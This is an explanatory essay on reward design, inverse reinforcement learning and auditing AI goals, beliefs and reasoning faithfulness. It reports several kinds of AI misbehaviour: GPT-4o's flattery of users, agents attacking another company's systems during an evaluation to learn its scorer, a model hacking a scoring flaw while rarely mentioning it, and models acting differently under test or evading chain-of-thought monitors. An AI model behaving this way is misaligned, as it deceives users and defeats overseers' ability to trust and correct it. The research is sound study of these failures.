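Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and of lotteries between histories. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function u represents it. A suitable reward is then easy to define, because the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

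reward for step t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But to calculate them, someone may have to remember everything that has happened so far. Engineers normally use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal also satisfies a fifth axiom, which amounts to this equation:

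u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the first step, h is whatever follows it, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. The first step may therefore shrink the differences in value between possible futures, all in the same proportion, but it may not reverse them. If a delivery robot prefers arriving early to arriving late, that preference can be half as strong after it stops to recharge, but the robot can't start preferring to arrive late.

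Some very simple tasks break this rule. Suppose a robot inspects two warehouses in turn and can use either a heat scan or a camera in each. Its owner wants it to use each method once, in either order. With a Markov reward, the possible totals are:

| First warehouse | Second warehouse | Total reward | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | Camera | r₁(heat) + r₂(camera) | Yes |
| Camera | Heat | r₁(camera) + r₂(heat) | Yes |
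| Heat | Heat | r₁(heat) + r₂(heat) | No |
| Camera | Camera | r₁(camera) + r₂(camera) | No |

Together, the two acceptable totals contain each of the four numbers once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same sum, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner chooses. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example of this kind. It also describes a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

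The owner can solve her problem by letting the robot see a note of the first method when it is in the second warehouse, and rewarding it for using the other one. The limit therefore applies to rewards without memory, and a designer who notices it can often get around it. For any small environment with a complete description, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that either constructs a reward for the task or establishes that none exists. Nobody can write such a description of the environment in which a language model answers questions from the public. When they tried the algorithm on random tasks in tiny environments, nearly all the conditions they tested included some tasks with no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the machine will be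 used.

Extra memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a regulator tells a bank to make as much profit as it can while keeping its expected default rate at or below 5%. An ordinary lending plan earns $10 million with 5% of borrowers defaulting, an aggressive plan earns $20 million with 6%, and a cautious plan earns $4 million with 4%. The bank must prefer the ordinary plan to the aggressive one, which breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the bank uses its chosen plan or the cautious one. If it chooses the ordinary plan, it expects $7 million and a default rate of 4.5%. If it chooses the aggressive plan, it expects $12 million and a rate of 5%. Both choices are now within the limit, so the bank should prefer the aggressive plan.

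This reversal violates Independence, so no utility function represents the regulator's goal and no reward can express it, with or without memory. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on averages can violate both Independence and Continuity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives precise conditions for when Markovian rewards can express several classes of tasks, including multi-objective and risk-averse ones. The regulator's instruction is still sensible, because she cares about the bank's overall default rate. Developers can enforce such a limit separately from the reward, but the agent they train will then no longer obey all the axioms.

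### How goals fail

A reward can also express the wrong goal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People often like answers that flatter them, so training the model to earn better ratings could be expected to make it more flattering.

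Sometimes the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn just as much during training. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program by rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. The same may have happened in a more serious recent case. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If training had rewarded real success at tasks, the agents had learned to pursue high scores instead, but if it had rewarded high scores however the agents got them, the reward itself was wrong.

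A system can also have the right goal and pursue it badly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure this as the utility of the best answers minus the utility of the answers a model gives. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged answers against reference answers, scoring 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its own answers averaged 0.524, while those of a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.643, so Llama's answers fell short by the standard it applied as a judge. Qian and He report that training on human preferences reduces such gaps but doesn't remove them.

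"Irrationality" may be too harsh a word for this. A small model may be unable to write the better answers, and that inability wouldn't make it irrational under Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality. On mathematics problems, Qian and He give the rational answer a score of 1, which makes every wrong answer irrational, however hard the problem.

The distinctions still matter because each failure needs a different repair. OpenAI could change the reward, and Langosco and colleagues could train their program on levels with the coin in different places. Neither change would help a model that already has the right goal, but Qian and He found that combining several attempts into one answer did help. However, all three failures may look the same from the outside.

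### Learning goals from people who make mistakes

Because good rewards are hard to write, many researchers would rather have machines infer them from what people do. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want relies on something like it. The method has to separate what someone wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

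They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and forgetfulness. Suppose Maya can pay her loan instalment on time or pay it late with a $30 fee, and she always pays late. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of paying on time | Value of paying late | How she chooses |
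| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 0 | 1 | She takes the option with the higher value. |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | She takes the option with the lower value. |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She pays late whatever the values are. |
| Forgetful | 1 | 0 | She would take the option with the higher value, but she forgets the date. |

A machine that assumed Maya was acting rationally would help her pay late. Most people would think she probably forgets, in which case the machine should remind her.

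Watching Maya for longer doesn't show what she wants. A rational person who wanted to pay on time would set an alarm for the due date, but so would an anti-rational person who hated paying on time. For any planner and reward, there is an opposite planner that produces the same behaviour from the opposite reward in every situation. Any behaviour could also come from a planner that ignores rewards.

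Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The opposite explanation needs little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives at most a slight reason to reject it. (How slight depends on how much each extra bit counts. Under the weighting that AIXI uses, even a few extra bits make a real difference.)

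The indifferent explanation is a bigger problem, because it is probably simpler than the truth. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Maya's behaviour. The indifferent one needs almost nothing more, while the true one also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is, including, perhaps, that she forgets bills more often than birthdays. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the conclusion that she wants nothing.

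Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complicated. Their evidence is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that centuries of work haven't produced a simple rule for identifying them. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. This wouldn't solve the problem, because its inventor would already need to know the true explanation.

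A machine that guesses wrongly what a person wants can end up with the worst possible policy for them. If it always pays Maya's bill late and she wanted it paid on time, no other policy would have been worse for her. Tossing a coin each month would halve her greatest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can do better in general, because if any reward might be the true one, every policy loses at least half of the most it could lose under some reward.

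### Assumptions about human error

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't get from observing behaviour, such as that nobody enjoys paying a fee for nothing. Engineers can make the inference possible for a machine by giving it such assumptions too.

The most common one is *noisy rationality*, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. With two options, the formula is typically the same as the one in the previous section for fitting utilities to language models' choices.

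Suppose Maya pays late in 88% of months. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will infer that paying late is worth about 2 units of utility more to her than paying on time, and each further month of similar records will strengthen that inference. If it allowed for forgetting and took into account that she always pays on time when the bank reminds her, it would infer that she prefers to pay on time.

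The assumption that a customer who pays late forgot to pay can also be wrong. Another customer, Omar, may pay late on purpose because his wages arrive after the due date. If the machine treats this as forgetfulness and sets up automatic payment, it will overdraw his account.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that, when inferring a person's goals, wrongly assuming noisy rationality can be worse than ignoring her behaviour altogether. It also found that an irrational person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one if the machine models her correctly. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows only which one she prefers, but if she makes more mistakes when the options are close, her choices also show how much she prefers it.

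No model of human error will be perfect, so a great deal depends on what small flaws in the model do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have an answer that is partly reassuring. They prove that a tiny flaw can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe. Under smoother conditions, they prove that

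average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant c measures how sharply the observed behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If c is 4 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.01, so a typical error in the reward is at most about 0.1. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the average squared error. In experiments with simple grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and real players, small flaws in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward.

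*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a very wide class of models can't guarantee sound inference if they are even slightly wrong about a person's behaviour, how heavily she discounts the future, or how her surroundings work. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' more optimistic result, because they assume that the data determine a unique reward and that behaviour changes smoothly with it. They acknowledge that some simple navigation problems break the smoothness condition. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the models: adding known biases by hand, and learning the pattern of errors from data, which still requires some assumption about which behaviour is an error.

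### Reading a machine's goals from its choices

An inspector watching a lending program may not know what goal it has learned or how well it pursues that goal, which is the same problem a machine has when it watches Maya.

Even if the agent passes all of Andrews's tests, it might give inconsistent answers to questions she didn't ask, and she still won't know which goal it has. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), if we assume noisy rationality, then for any pattern of behaviour that gives every action at least a small chance, some reward rationalises it. That reward may not be the one that drives the agent.

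Assuming perfect rationality wouldn't fully identify the reward either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an ideal expert's behaviour determines her reward only up to a *potential*, which is roughly a bonus added when she enters a situation and subtracted when she leaves it. The additions and subtractions cancel out, so they don't affect her decisions, and nobody can detect them by watching her.

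The inspector most needs to know how the program would behave in new circumstances, which also depends on what it has learned about the world. Two programs may both refuse applicants who have recently changed jobs. One may have learned that changing jobs leads to missed payments, and the other that people in a declining local industry both change jobs and miss payments. Their decisions could be identical until the industry recovers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty by working out which actions remain possible for an agent when an observer doesn't know its model of the world.

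A program that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Volkswagen wrote software that detected official emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. A learning system might acquire a similar rule through training, without anyone writing it.

The inspector could look inside the program instead. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want to win his money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She calls in either case, but if she were a short program, a reader could tell which explanation was right by checking whether the program calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

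This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's weights don't have names, so researchers first have to work out what each part represents. To do that, they have to make their own assumptions about what counts as a belief, a goal or a mistake.

### Whether stated reasons are the operative ones

Language models seem easier to check because they can write out their reasoning, which an inspector could read to see whether each refusal rests on a good reason. This check is useful only if the reasoning has high *faithfulness*, the degree to which the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

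In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

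They also trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned doing so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Checking only the reasoning would have missed nearly every case in those five tasks.

These hints are a hard test because a model can copy the professor's answer without working anything out. Later in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more revealing when a model can't do the task without it. A model that needs several lines of arithmetic to reach a bad decision has to write the arithmetic somewhere. An inspector therefore has better grounds for trusting the written reasoning behind a complicated fraud than the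 reasons given for an ordinary refusal. But prejudice in lending is probably closer to the professor's hint, since a model may refuse an applicant because of her postcode and then write a sensible explanation based on her debts.

A bank can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by changing only the postcode in an application and running it again. If the decision changes and the reasons don't mention the postcode, they are unfaithful. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it finds only influences that someone thinks to test.

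### Whether stated beliefs explain choices

Beliefs are easier to check than reasons because decision theory specifies which action a belief supports. Yamin and colleagues, whose training experiments the previous section described, used cases in which how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be determines how likely an event must be before a model should act. A tester can keep the evidence fixed, vary how bad the mistakes are, and infer a probability from the model's choices.

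Suppose a model estimates that a student has a 30% chance of dropping out. The five pairs of costs that Yamin and colleagues used give thresholds for offering support of about 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%. The model should offer support only at the first two thresholds. If it offers support only at the 9% threshold, its decisions are consistent with a chance between about 9% and 17%, not its 30% estimate.

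A model could also pass by choosing first and then reporting a probability that fits. If it should act only when the probability is above 9%, it might do nothing and report 5%. Yamin and colleagues therefore also ask for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention costs. If the model gives 30% there, its answer of 5% was probably a rationalisation.

Some difference between the two answers is to be expected, since models vary from one attempt to the next. Yamin and colleagues average five answers from the separate conversation and calculate how large the gap would be from random variation alone:

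expected gap = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the typical spread of the probabilities the model gives with its decisions, and σ_A is the spread of those it gives when asked separately. If both are 10 percentage points, the expected gap is about 8.7 points even when the costs have no effect on the model's belief. A tester who ignored this would wrongly conclude that the costs had changed the model's belief.

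Larger models' actions can also diverge from their stated beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2026), Arka Pal and colleagues found that language models often bet against their own confident forecasts in a prediction market. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model's reported probability explains its decision, but can measure how often it does for a particular kind of decision.

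### What someone could certify today

A regulator could certify how well a program performs on a defined class of decisions. For example, she could certify that on applications for personal loans under $20,000 at a particular bank, the program's decisions follow from its stated probabilities and the bank's stated costs, and don't change if only the applicant's postcode changes.

If a tester checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the system's true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. A bank that uses the system to make a million decisions a year could still have as many as 1,000 failures.

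The number applies only to cases like those in the sample. If only 30 of the 3,000 applicants had no credit history, the limit for that group is about 10%, which the overall result doesn't show. The certificate also no longer applies if the developer updates the model, the bank starts serving a new region, or a recession changes who applies. Consistency checks are quick to repeat because they need only the program's answers, but checking whether its probabilities are accurate takes much longer because the bank has to wait to see who repays.

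The regulator could not certify in this way that the program is rational in general, because she would have to sample from every decision it might ever face, and nobody knows how to draw that sample. Even for personal loans, the certificate would show only that the program behaved acceptably in cases where she could say what acceptable behaviour was, not that it has the right goal.

Foster describes agents that make their plans as they run, and these are even harder to certify. An agent told to keep a website running might restart the server, rent another, rewrite the website's code, or email the supplier. Its designers never listed these actions, so there is no obvious class of decisions to sample from.

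The operator can create such a class by restricting what the agent may do on its own. A bank might let an agent investigate a customer's complaint however it likes, but send every proposed refund through a separate program with a few fixed rules. Engineers could test that program on thousands of refunds, or prove properties of it, as Dennis and colleagues did for their symbolic agents. The certificate would cover the refunds but not the investigation, where the agent might still misunderstand the complaint.
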